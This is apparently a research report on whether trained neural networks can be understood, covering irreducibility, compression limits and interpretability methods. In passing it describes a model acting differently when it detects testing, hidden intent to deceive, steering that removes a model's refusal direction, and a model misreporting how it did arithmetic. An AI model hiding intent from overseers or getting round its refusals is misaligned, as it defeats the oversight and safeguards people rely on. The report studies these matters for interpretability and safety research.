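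The same library shows that a Turing-complete system can be easy to understand, because its designers chose every weight and know what each one does. But if such a network had unlimited precision and time, no method could answer every question about what it would eventually output. Undecidability can therefore rule out complete understanding, as this report uses the term, even when people can explain how the system works.

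Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving facts about one particular program. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print the password. Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that such proofs are possible, for instance by limiting the number of steps and passing every output through a filter. If payment software rejects any refund above £100, the agent cannot make a larger one through that software, whatever its network computes. This works only for properties that someone can turn into a reliable check, which is not easy for a rule like "never mislead a customer".

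A sceptic can answer that some true facts about particular programs have no proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unproved if it is strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list. An AI system could therefore be safe even if its safety cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. The argument does not show which actual AI systems, if any, are in this position.

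### Finding regularities in an irreducible system

Rice's and Gödel's results are theorems, but most of the debate is about the claim that trained networks are irreducible, which is a conjecture. The comparisons with ecosystems and markets are analogies.

Even if a system is irreducible, it can contain regularities. In Rule 30, every row from row 2 onwards starts with 1, 1, 0, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. Both facts follow from the table, so we know that row one million starts with 1, 1, 0, 0 without computing the rows before it. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of reducibility and says that every irreducible system has them. He gives the example of a gas, which follows simple laws although its molecules move in very complicated ways.

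In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think neural networks have many such regularities. They point to simple laws for how performance improves with scale, and to simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions. They expect these results to grow into a "mechanics" of learning, like the branches of physics that describe large numbers of particles with a few averages. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), which treats training as a complex dynamical system, also suggests looking for the right amount of detail to ignore.

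Wolfram answers that the regularities may not concern anything we want to know. A recording of brain waves shows regular rhythms without revealing what the person is thinking, and a smooth training curve may be just as uninformative about how a model processes information. Simon and colleagues partly agree, since they expect their theory to be too low-level for answering questions about meaning without help from interpretability. The circuit for state capitals is better evidence against Wolfram, because it is a regularity in how Claude processes information and it works for more than one state. We don't know how much of Claude's behaviour depends on such regularities.

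### Explaining without exact prediction

In the discussion of Park's post, a commenter, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. Nobody can predict its exact moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Erik suggested that researchers might likewise find the part of an AI system that checks whether it is being tested, change the result of that check, and see whether the system starts to misbehave. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but didn't think irreducibility ruled it out. Another commenter, Beth, said that the same argument would rule out predicting people, because human brains are at least as complicated, yet we predict people quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge.

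Park accepted that such broad predictions are possible but doubted that studying internals would produce them. Biologists learned from behaviour that evolution had given animals a drive for sex rather than a drive to leave as many descendants as possible, and the genes behind the sex drive are still poorly understood. He thought an AI system's intention to deceive would be similarly hard to find in its weights. He also argued that an account based on tested situations might fail in a new one.

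That last point applies to almost every science. A commenter replied that Park sometimes asked for predictions that are likely to hold and sometimes for predictions that are guaranteed to hold. Predictions usually carry over well to new situations in chemistry but often don't in ecology, and nobody can say in advance which field interpretability will resemble. Park's objection is strongest when a company wants a guarantee before releasing a powerful agent, and much weaker when someone wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

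Wolfram would agree with Ayonrinde and Jaburi that knowing every calculation does not automatically produce a higher-level understanding. But he claims that for many trained systems the higher level does not exist.

### Whether trained networks are irreducible

One reason to doubt Wolfram's claim is that useful networks give good answers on inputs they have never seen. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. When they reverse-engineered the network, they found that it had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotation. A memorised list of answers would not have covered new sums, so the network had to find some regularity in the examples.

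Most of Wolfram's tasks did not require this. A pattern that has to last 50 steps always starts from the same cell, so the array has only one case to get right and can succeed by luck as well as by a mechanism. When an array learned the simple function, its training examples covered every valid input. The main exception was a tiny transformer that continued a sine wave far beyond its training data, but it failed on a more complicated curve.

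A sceptic can reply that a network may find a regularity but use it in a way that people can't follow. Arithmetic has a short rule because people defined it that way, while the regularities in language may have no short statement. A network could depend on thousands of them at once and combine them through a calculation that nobody can simplify. This is a reasonable reply, but a sceptic who makes it gives up some of Wolfram's claim, because the structure of the network's data would then explain its success.

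Simon and colleagues collect evidence that different networks learn similar structure. Image generators with different designs have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations become more like those of image models. Wolfram's arrays, by contrast, seemed to work in a different way each time he repeated the search. We would not expect this much agreement if large networks were also built from arbitrary accidents. But the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and two networks can be alike even if we can't understand how either one works.

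Researchers can test for irreducibility one behaviour at a time. They can write an account of how a model does something, use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts without running the model, and measure how much computation this saves. If the predictions are good and take much less computation than running the model, that behaviour is reducible. If the attempt fails, the behaviour may be irreducible, or the researchers may have missed the right account. A sceptic can therefore accept every success and still expect the remaining behaviours to be irreducible, though failed attempts alone could not prove it.

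## The argument from compression: a short explanation of a huge model

A readable account of a model could save a great deal of computation and still be far too long for anyone to take in. Some sceptics think length is the real obstacle. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can grasp only a short explanation.
2. Nobody can shorten a capable model much without losing some of what it does.
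3. So no explanation of a capable model is both complete and short enough to grasp.

The conclusion follows only if "short" means the same thing in both premises, so a good deal depends on how we measure length.

### Description length

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies it to AI systems. If f is the function a network computes, then

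K(f) = the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to K for large objects, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length. A bigger drawback is that no method can calculate K exactly for every object, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* If someone compresses a network to a tenth of its size, its shortest description is at most a tenth as long as the original file, but it might be much shorter.

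The second premise gets much of its appeal from a counting argument. A one-kilobyte text has 8,000 bits, so texts of that length can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ files. A one-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion such files. If each file needs its own description, there are far too few short texts to describe them all. Fewer than one file in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the file itself.

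This theorem is about all possible files taken together. From it we know what to expect of a file made by tossing a coin for every bit, but we can't conclude that a particular huge file has no short description. A terabyte of zeros, for example, has a very short one. Trained weights aren't produced by coin tosses either, because training fits them to regularities in the data.

File size also exaggerates how much there is to describe, because many different files contain effectively the same network. If we double the incoming weights and the constant of a neuron that uses the rule max(0, …), and halve its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same. We can also put a layer's 10,000 neurons in any of about 2¹¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ orders without changing what the network does, so an explanation doesn't need to record the order.

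### How far trained networks shrink

Engineers have three main ways of compressing a network. Pruning deletes weights, quantisation rounds them so that each takes fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. All three work to some extent, which they would not if the weights were random.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested quantisation on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They restricted each parameter to a fixed number of values (16 values, for example, take 4 bits) and looked for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, the models needed more and more values. This supports the second premise, since it suggests that less of the file is spare once a model has learned more. The compressed versions were also far from perfect copies, because a rise of 0.5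 is a serious loss of quality for a good model. However, they also prove that redundancy can make networks much more compressible than their parameter counts suggest, and they cite pruning research going back to 1989.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can memorise. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space went unused. If the same figure held for a one-terabyte model with 16-bit parameters, the model could hold about 225 gigabytes (225 million kilobytes) of memorised information. That is still a large amount, though it is less than a quarter of the file's size.

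How well a model compresses also depends on what it has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that skills such as reasoning and following instructions compress well. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023 on standard tests. Obscure facts do not compress like this. Nobody can work out a university's founding year from general principles, and storing it takes about nine bits even if we already know the rough date. Li asked 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size.

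The second premise therefore looks right for facts but only partly right for skills. Facts are less of an obstacle to understanding a model, because an explanation could describe where the model stores founding dates and how it retrieves them without listing every date. A telephone directory is also hard to compress but easy to understand. Abilities such as recognising sarcasm are harder to explain because they are neither a list nor a short rule.

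### Go, balloons and the training recipe

Two years after co-writing the study of the games console chip, Kording made the compression argument with Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of priority can't be beaten. Go has no such list, and people have long tried to put good play into instructional books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a long tail, meaning that however many of the most important rules a player has learned, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

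Lillicrap and Kording expect general systems to be even harder to compress than a Go program, because a system that can both play Go and recognise objects needs the knowledge for both. Much of this knowledge is arbitrary and doesn't follow from a general principle. For example, most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know a comparable amount about many of them. Lillicrap and Kording also cite distillation studies in which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, or 200 kilobytes at 16 bits per parameter. They stress that even the compressed networks made no sense to a human reader.

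Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest understanding a network through its training recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the layers are arranged), the objective (what training rewards) and the learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). The recipe for a network that recognises objects can take fewer than 100 lines of code. People can understand it, teach it and adapt it to new problems, whereas the finished weights are of little use beyond the original task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise focus on how brains develop and learn. Some neuroscientists hope for a compact description at a middle level, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this will work for complicated tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable but each brain cell may be unique.

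The recipe is a good answer to some questions, such as what will happen if we make a network deeper. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", because the same recipe applied to different text would produce a model with different answers. An engineer who wants to know why a finished model refused a request has to examine the model itself.

The Go example also shows a problem with using Kolmogorov complexity in this argument. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its training data came from the rules of the game. A program containing those rules, the training code and the random numbers it started from could recreate the finished network. That program might be quite short, which would make the network highly compressible by Kolmogorov's measure. But reading the program wouldn't explain why AlphaZero made a particular move, and recreating the network would require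 repeating the whole training run. For a language model, such a program would also have to include the training text, which can be far larger than the model itself. Morris and colleagues mention a model of about 32 gigabytes that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

The shortest description of a network can therefore be useless as an explanation, and a useful explanation may have to be much longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They regard explanations as a special kind of compression, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The sceptics' case gets stronger if readable explanations have to be longer, but measuring how far a network can be compressed doesn't settle whether it can be understood.

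### A terabyte against a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott put the argument most simply in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. Researchers want an account of such a model that is detailed but short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress the model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph of text. If someone could, they add, that might mean the model itself could be far smaller.

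They support this with a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, from a 2018 interview. Discussing a network that decides whether a picture shows a pedestrian, Hinton said that if simple rules could do that, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

Both points are persuasive evidence that a paragraph couldn't replace the model, but an explanation doesn't have to replace it. Researchers can explain in a few sentences how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin, even though nobody could build Claude from those sentences. Hinton's remark likewise rules out a simple rule for recognising pedestrians, but not a long account of how edges, curves and limbs combine into a pedestrian. A one-paragraph limit is also very strict, and no physiology textbook would meet it.

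Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument, which is that a summary leaves out rare cases. They say that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the cases where things go wrong. An explanation that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of a billion requests is still wrong about a million of them. Those errors may be harmful, because a summary is most likely to omit whatever is unusual. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that trying to explain things leads people to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. A neat explanation could therefore make an auditor less likely to notice a dangerous exception. This is a good reason not to rely on a short summary when checking a model for safety, although a longer explanation might cover the exceptions.

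### What the formal results prove

Rao's central theorem states that if an explanation g has a shorter description than the model f, then g must give a different output from f on at least one input. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have a description shorter than its shortest one, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. The relevant length is that of the model's shortest description, not its file, and nobody knows that length. The "at least one input" could be a single meaningless prompt that nobody would type. The theorem doesn't establish how often a shorter explanation goes wrong, or whether the errors matter.

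Rao argues that regulators must limit the complexity of AI systems, accept explanations with more than negligible error, or give up the requirement that people can understand the explanations. This holds if "negligible" means a guarantee for every input. If regulators care about average error, or only want to know why a bank refused one loan, the theorem does not force this choice. Rao suggests that the European Union's AI Act may ask for contradictory things when it requires users to be able to interpret a system's output, but a user can interpret one output without an explanation of the entire system.

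In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a toy problem to measure how much accuracy a shorter account loses. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They found that these models pay more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copy whichever number gets the most attention. They then used this explanation to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy, and measured each proof's length by counting its calculations.

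| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the model divides into separate pathways | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first reduction made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The models were just as accurate throughout, and only what the researchers could prove about them changed. The guarantee also depended on more than the proof's length, since another proof of about 2 million calculations, which left out one technique, guaranteed only 35%.

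The guarantees weakened because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Removing one small component barely changed the models' accuracy. But without an account of how the omitted parts combine, Gross and colleagues had to allow for the possibility that they all pushed towards a wrong answer. These allowances add up quickly from one part of a model to the next. This is a serious problem for getting guarantees about large models, which have far more parts.

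In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) put the trade-off into a formula:

full description of the model = explanation + corrections.

For English past tenses, for example, "add -ed" is a short explanation, and the list of irregular verbs is the correction. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on the error and looking for the shortest explanation within it. To rule out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", they require an explanation to include enough detail to reconstruct each part it covers. They also accept that the length of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and computing power. "This neuron computes XOR" is a short explanation only for someone who already knows what XOR is. The limit in the first premise can therefore change as people learn new concepts.

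The shortest explanation of a model may not be the most readable. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that, at a given reconstruction error, a sparse autoencoder needs more bits if each of its features has to stand for one thing. Combined features such as "Texas jazz" can need fewer bits.

### Reading an explanation in parts

The simplest reply to the sceptics is that people can consult a long explanation in parts, as doctors do with the medical literature. Even complete understanding requires only an account that people can search quickly, not a short one. A computer, for example, can find any entry in a sorted list of a billion in about 30 steps.

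This works only if people can understand one part without first understanding all the others. Gauderis and colleagues require the parts of a good explanation to make sense separately and, when combined, to account for the whole. Whether trained networks can be divided this way is an open question, but a small language model with 67 million parameters provides some encouraging evidence. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split its weights into simple pieces that add up to the originals. For any one input, the model needed only a small fraction of the pieces to behave normally. The researchers trained the pieces to pass a severe test, in which they removed the supposedly unnecessary ones in whatever combination did the most damage. They also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. A model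 with 200 billion parameters is about 3,000 times larger and may not divide as neatly.

If it did, a question about one behaviour would need only a small part of the full account. Rao proves a modest version of this. For a given length, the best explanation of a limited range of inputs is at least as accurate on that range as the best explanation of all inputs, because the second explanation also covers that range. How much detail a person needs also depends on their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that steering a model roughly takes less precision than guaranteeing its safety.

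Looking things up helps less when people don't know what to look for. An engineer who wants to know why a model refused a particular request can start from that request, but an auditor who wants to know whether any phrase would make the model reveal a password may have to read the entire account, and at 225 million kilobytes it is too long for anyone to read.

### Explanations that only a machine can hold

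An AI system might be able to read a full explanation of a huge network. AI agents already write descriptions of individual neurons, and a later system could maintain an account of a whole network and search it on request. The compression argument doesn't rule this out, because its first premise is about people. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest that superhuman AI systems might understand trained networks even if humans never can.

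It is less clear whether that would count as understanding the network. It should if the AI system acts as a librarian, finding the relevant pages of an account written in terms people know. A researcher could then read those pages and test their claims with an intervention.

The harder case is an account that no person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that affect a model's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. They hope there are few of these. Under their strong principle of explanatory optimism, people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak principle covers only most of the important behaviour. They present both as conjectures and offer no argument that either is true. They warn that if both are false, people may end up living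 in a world built on knowledge that no human understands.

To show that it understands a network, an AI system should have to pass the same tests as a human researcher, such as predicting what will happen when someone switches off a part that nobody has switched off before. Storing the information can't be enough, since a copy of the network does that. People could check many of the system's predictions by experiment, even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind them.

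Mathematical proofs offer another way to check. Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a general argument that a certain calculation can never overstate a model's accuracy with the calculation itself. A person can read the argument, which is short compared with the model, and leave the calculation to a computer. If an AI system produced proofs like this about a large model, people would have good reason to believe the results even without understanding why they were true. That might be enough for a company that needs to know its payment agent will never exceed a refund limit, but not for a scientist who wants to know how the agent makes decisions.

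## The argument from complex systems: whether components are the right level

Even if an AI system held a complete account of every neuron and could answer any question about it, that account might still describe the network at the wrong level, just as a list of every air molecule's position would be the wrong level for a weather forecast. Some sceptics therefore want researchers to start with larger patterns rather than build up an understanding of networks from their parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who also made the terabyte-to-paragraph argument, make this case in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers.

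### Many weak interactions

Hendrycks and Hiscott class today's AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear interactions between them. An interaction is nonlinear if the effect of changing two things together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Complex systems also have emergent properties, which appear only when there are enough components. Meteorologists study higher-level patterns instead of tracing molecules, and most psychologists do the same instead of trying to explain a person's behaviour by adding up what every neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also study higher-level patterns.

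Testing components can fail in such a system. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to a signal, and a model refuses a request whenever the signal is above 5. On a dangerous request, all of them are active, so the signal is 10 and the model refuses. Switching off one neuron lowers the signal to 9.99, and switching off 499 lowers it to 5.01, so the model still refuses. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they produce the refusal.

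Real models may work a little like this. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and take this as strong evidence that how the components are organised is more informative than the components themselves.

They also compare models with people. A driver often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors played a part. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's decisions when people can't explain their own. This comparison is weaker, because researchers can inspect a model's neurons, which drivers can't do with their own. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was false, but the attribution graph still showed the two separate routes it had used.

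The weather comparison also supports their case less than it seems to. Forecasters' computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, which is still a mechanistic account, with larger parts. It works because nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, so averaging over a box loses almost nothing of interest. Neurons aren't interchangeable in this way, which is why Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could summarise a brain as physicists summarise a gas. The comparison is a good reason to look for parts of the right size, but not to stop explaining systems through their parts.

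### The list of disappointing methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, saying that interpretability has repeatedly produced short-lived excitement and that none of its findings has held up over time.

Their list starts with feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. Many of these images are too strange to match with any human concept. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to a model's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they gave some of the model's layers random values. In 2021 another group looked for the sentences that most excited one neuron in BERT and saw a convincing pattern, but in a different collection of text the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

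The most relevant case for large language models is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. The group performed worse when they slightly changed the task's format, so it could be only part of the explanation. The list ends with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

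This record is a good reason to distrust early announcements, but it proves less about components than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Saliency maps only rate the parts of an input and don't take the network apart. The BERT result shows that researchers should test a neuron on more than one collection of text. The list also leaves out the curve detectors, which researchers rebuilt by hand, and the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier. The Chinchilla result is harder to dismiss because researchers found a mechanism, but it failed to carry over to a nearly identical task.

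### Finding a direction and using it

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, as an alternative. This top-down approach studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits.

To find a pattern for honesty, for example, researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they ask the model to tell the truth or to lie. They run the model on both prompts, record its activations at one layer, and subtract one list from the other. The average over all the pairs is a direction:

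v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻),

where a⁺ is the list of activations for a truthful prompt and a⁻ the list for the matching lying prompt.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. Two truthful prompts produce (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the matching lying prompts produce (1, 2) and (0, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, 1), which average to (2, 0). The second neuron's differences cancel out because they were unrelated to honesty. Scaling the average to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0).

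Researchers can use this direction to read the model's state. They multiply new activations by the direction, number by number, and add the results:

score = v · a.

The truthful prompts score 3 and 2 and the lying ones score 1 and 0, so 1.5 is a sensible cut-off. A new text with activations (2.6, 5) scores 2.6, which is on the truthful side.

They can also use it to steer the model by adding some amount α of the direction while the model runs:

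a′ = a + αv.

With α = −2, the activations (2.6, 5) become (0.6, 5), on the lying side, and the later layers continue from there.

This solves the problem with the 1,000 weak neurons, because a direction that covers all of them adds up their contributions and lets a researcher change them together. Subtracting 0.006 from each lowers the signal from 10 to 4, and the model stops refusing. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement of its interpretability team's aims, gives a real example. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers have also used the approach to make models more honest, remove knowledge that people could misuse, and edit models' values.

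Researchers can use this method without knowing how the model computes the direction or what the later layers do with it. That makes the method quick, but it also leaves a good deal unexplained. Researchers may not even know what the direction represents, as in the search for a "truth direction."

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers give a model statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and train a probe to predict from the activations alone whether each statement is true. One early probe was trained only on affirmative statements, and it failed when later researchers tested it on statements containing "not". Subsequent work found two directions in the activations. True statements are always on the same side along one direction, while true and false statements swap sides along the other when the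 sentence is negative. Both directions separate true affirmative statements from false ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn either direction or a mixture.

Working top-down can still produce a false explanation, because researchers have to guess which concept to look for. Even a probe that handles negation might be tracking something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe, rather than truth itself. Researchers studying a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours".

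The dispute between the two approaches is partly about which work to call "mechanistic". Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count representation engineering as mechanistic because they allow a mechanism's parts to be patterns spread over many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues' features are also such patterns. The substantive difference is whether researchers then trace how one pattern produces the next.

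### The car and the elephant

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people who want a system with understandable parts could design one instead of searching for such parts in a trained network. He compared this to the choice facing someone who needs safe transport and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. They can repair the car, or study the elephant until they know how to make it safe and predictable. Krueger thought interpretability researchers had chosen to study the elephant. He asked why, if intelligence depends on simple principles that people could recognise inside a network, it would be easier to extract them than to build them into a system deliberately. If there are no such principles, he didn't expect taking networks apart to make them safe.

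In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, Krueger described this as a choice between engineering and reverse engineering. Engineers start with systems that people understand and try to make them more capable, while interpretability researchers start with capable systems and try to understand them. He suspected that both approaches would face the same difficulty, and he was happy for people to pursue both.

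Recognising how something works can be much easier than inventing it, though. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood round the body more than 300 years before surgeons could implant an artificial one. Krueger considered a version of this reply and objected that it assumes people can reliably recognise a good interpretation when they see one. The spurious "carry" and the probes on random networks make this a fair worry, but it applies to some methods more than others, and a researcher can test a proposed mechanism without being able to design a language model.

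John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, questions whether the designed system would be any easier to understand. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the calculations don't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced the labels with random strings, a reader would have to work out what each variable stood for, just as they do with neurons. Even a variable labelled "tree" may not reliably track trees. Wentworth thinks people can at least see that they don't understand a neural network, because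 its parts don't have labels that suggest they do.

A commenter on his post agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. If a designed model needs five variables to do what a network does with 5,000 parameters, the designed model is clearly easier to understand. But if it needs a trillion variables and the network has a quadrillion parameters, nobody understands either. No one has built a designed system that matches a large language model, so we can't say which case would apply, and the designed system may also be enormous and only seem understandable.

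### What biology has managed to explain

Biologists have studied grown systems for centuries, and both sides appeal to their experience. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to copy the life sciences. Biologists break an activity into simpler functions (decomposition), look for the parts that perform them (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their account (recomposition). Each tool picks up only one kind of information, so biologists combine several and use the results to choose the next experiment.

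Kästner and Crook find all three steps in the work on curve detectors, whose circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They regard the hand-built copy as a severe test, which the account would probably have failed if it were wrong.

Another of their examples shows what studying components can add to testing behaviour. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when people stuck a paper label that read "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. But Kästner and Crook want explanations of whole systems, and these examples cover one circuit and one kind of neuron.

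Neuroscientists have had similar success with some circuits but more trouble with the cortex. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026), Bence Ölveczky of Harvard University recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases he could follow signals from one group of specialised cells to the next and explain each step by the properties of the neurons and their connections. He then moved to the cortex, where many complex behaviours have "stubbornly resisted mechanistic explanations". He now thinks neuroscience may need a new concept of understanding.

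His research on rats suggests one reason for the difficulty. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Teacher and performer*, he discusses rats that learn a task similar to playing the piano. His group describes the motor cortex as a teacher, and studies how the brain switches between two circuits that solve the same problem, only one of which is in the cortex. An experimenter who silenced a brain region with this teaching role after training could easily conclude that it had nothing to do with the skill.

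The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* makes a related complaint about studies of fear. Researchers can make a rodent freeze by stimulating certain neurons in its amygdala, which shows that those neurons can drive freezing. Explaining how a brain produces behaviour over time is a much bigger step.

Other neuroscientists want more detail. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes to observe and control every neuron of the worm *C. elegans*, map the brain down to its molecules, and build a model from the results. People who study artificial networks already have comparable data, but the data have not been enough to understand the networks. Marder warned in *Understanding Brains* (2015) that as data pile up, researchers may depend more on intuition about how to analyse them.

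Biology therefore doesn't support the general claim that nobody can understand a complex system from its components. The retina is complex, yet studying its components has helped explain how it works. This approach has worked best where a process passes through specialised parts in a recognisable order, and less well where the work is widely distributed or more than one circuit can do it. Language models seem to contain both kinds of process. The steps Claude takes from Dallas to Austin resemble the songbird example, while questions where either of two separate sets of neurons could change the answer are more like the example of Ölveczky's rats.

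### Training history, general laws and behaviour

Representation engineering is one proposed alternative to studying components, and studying how networks develop during training is another. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, thinks most of her colleagues pay too little attention to training. Biologists explain many features of an organism by its evolution, and she wants AI researchers to explain features of a network by how they arose.

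Saphra's best example concerns networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, the network performed better, so the neurons may be vestigial, like a whale's hip bones, even though they seem necessary. Saphra doesn't think that switching off a neuron in the finished network settles whether it is vestigial, because the neuron may simply interact strongly with many other parts.

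The timing of changes during training provides additional evidence. In one type of language model, an internal structure appeared during training, and immediately afterwards the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. Researchers can also train the same model many times from different random starting points and check whether the runs that develop a structure also develop the ability. This is better evidence than a single finished model can provide. But companies rarely share intermediate versions of their models, and few outsiders can afford to train a large model even once. Saphra's approach still involves identifying parts, so it adds to the study of components rather than replacing it.

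Physicists often ignore the parts. Simon and colleagues expect a "mechanics" of learning, and want their theory to relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. They compare it to the study of water in a pipe. Nobody can easily calculate the path of a turbulent flow, but an engineer can use a single quantity, the Reynolds number, to predict whether a flow will be turbulent.

Training has some rules of this kind. Developers choose how many examples a network sees before each adjustment of its weights, and how large the adjustments are. If they double both and make half as many adjustments, training often follows nearly the same course. Theorists have also worked out how to choose such settings on a small model so that they stay close to the best ones for a much larger model. Developers can use these rules to make predictions about systems that nobody understands in detail, which saves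 a lot of expensive trial and error.

Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to describe everything, and say that a map with all the detail of the world would be as big as the world. They focus on averages, which can hide the rare responses that matter most to an auditor.

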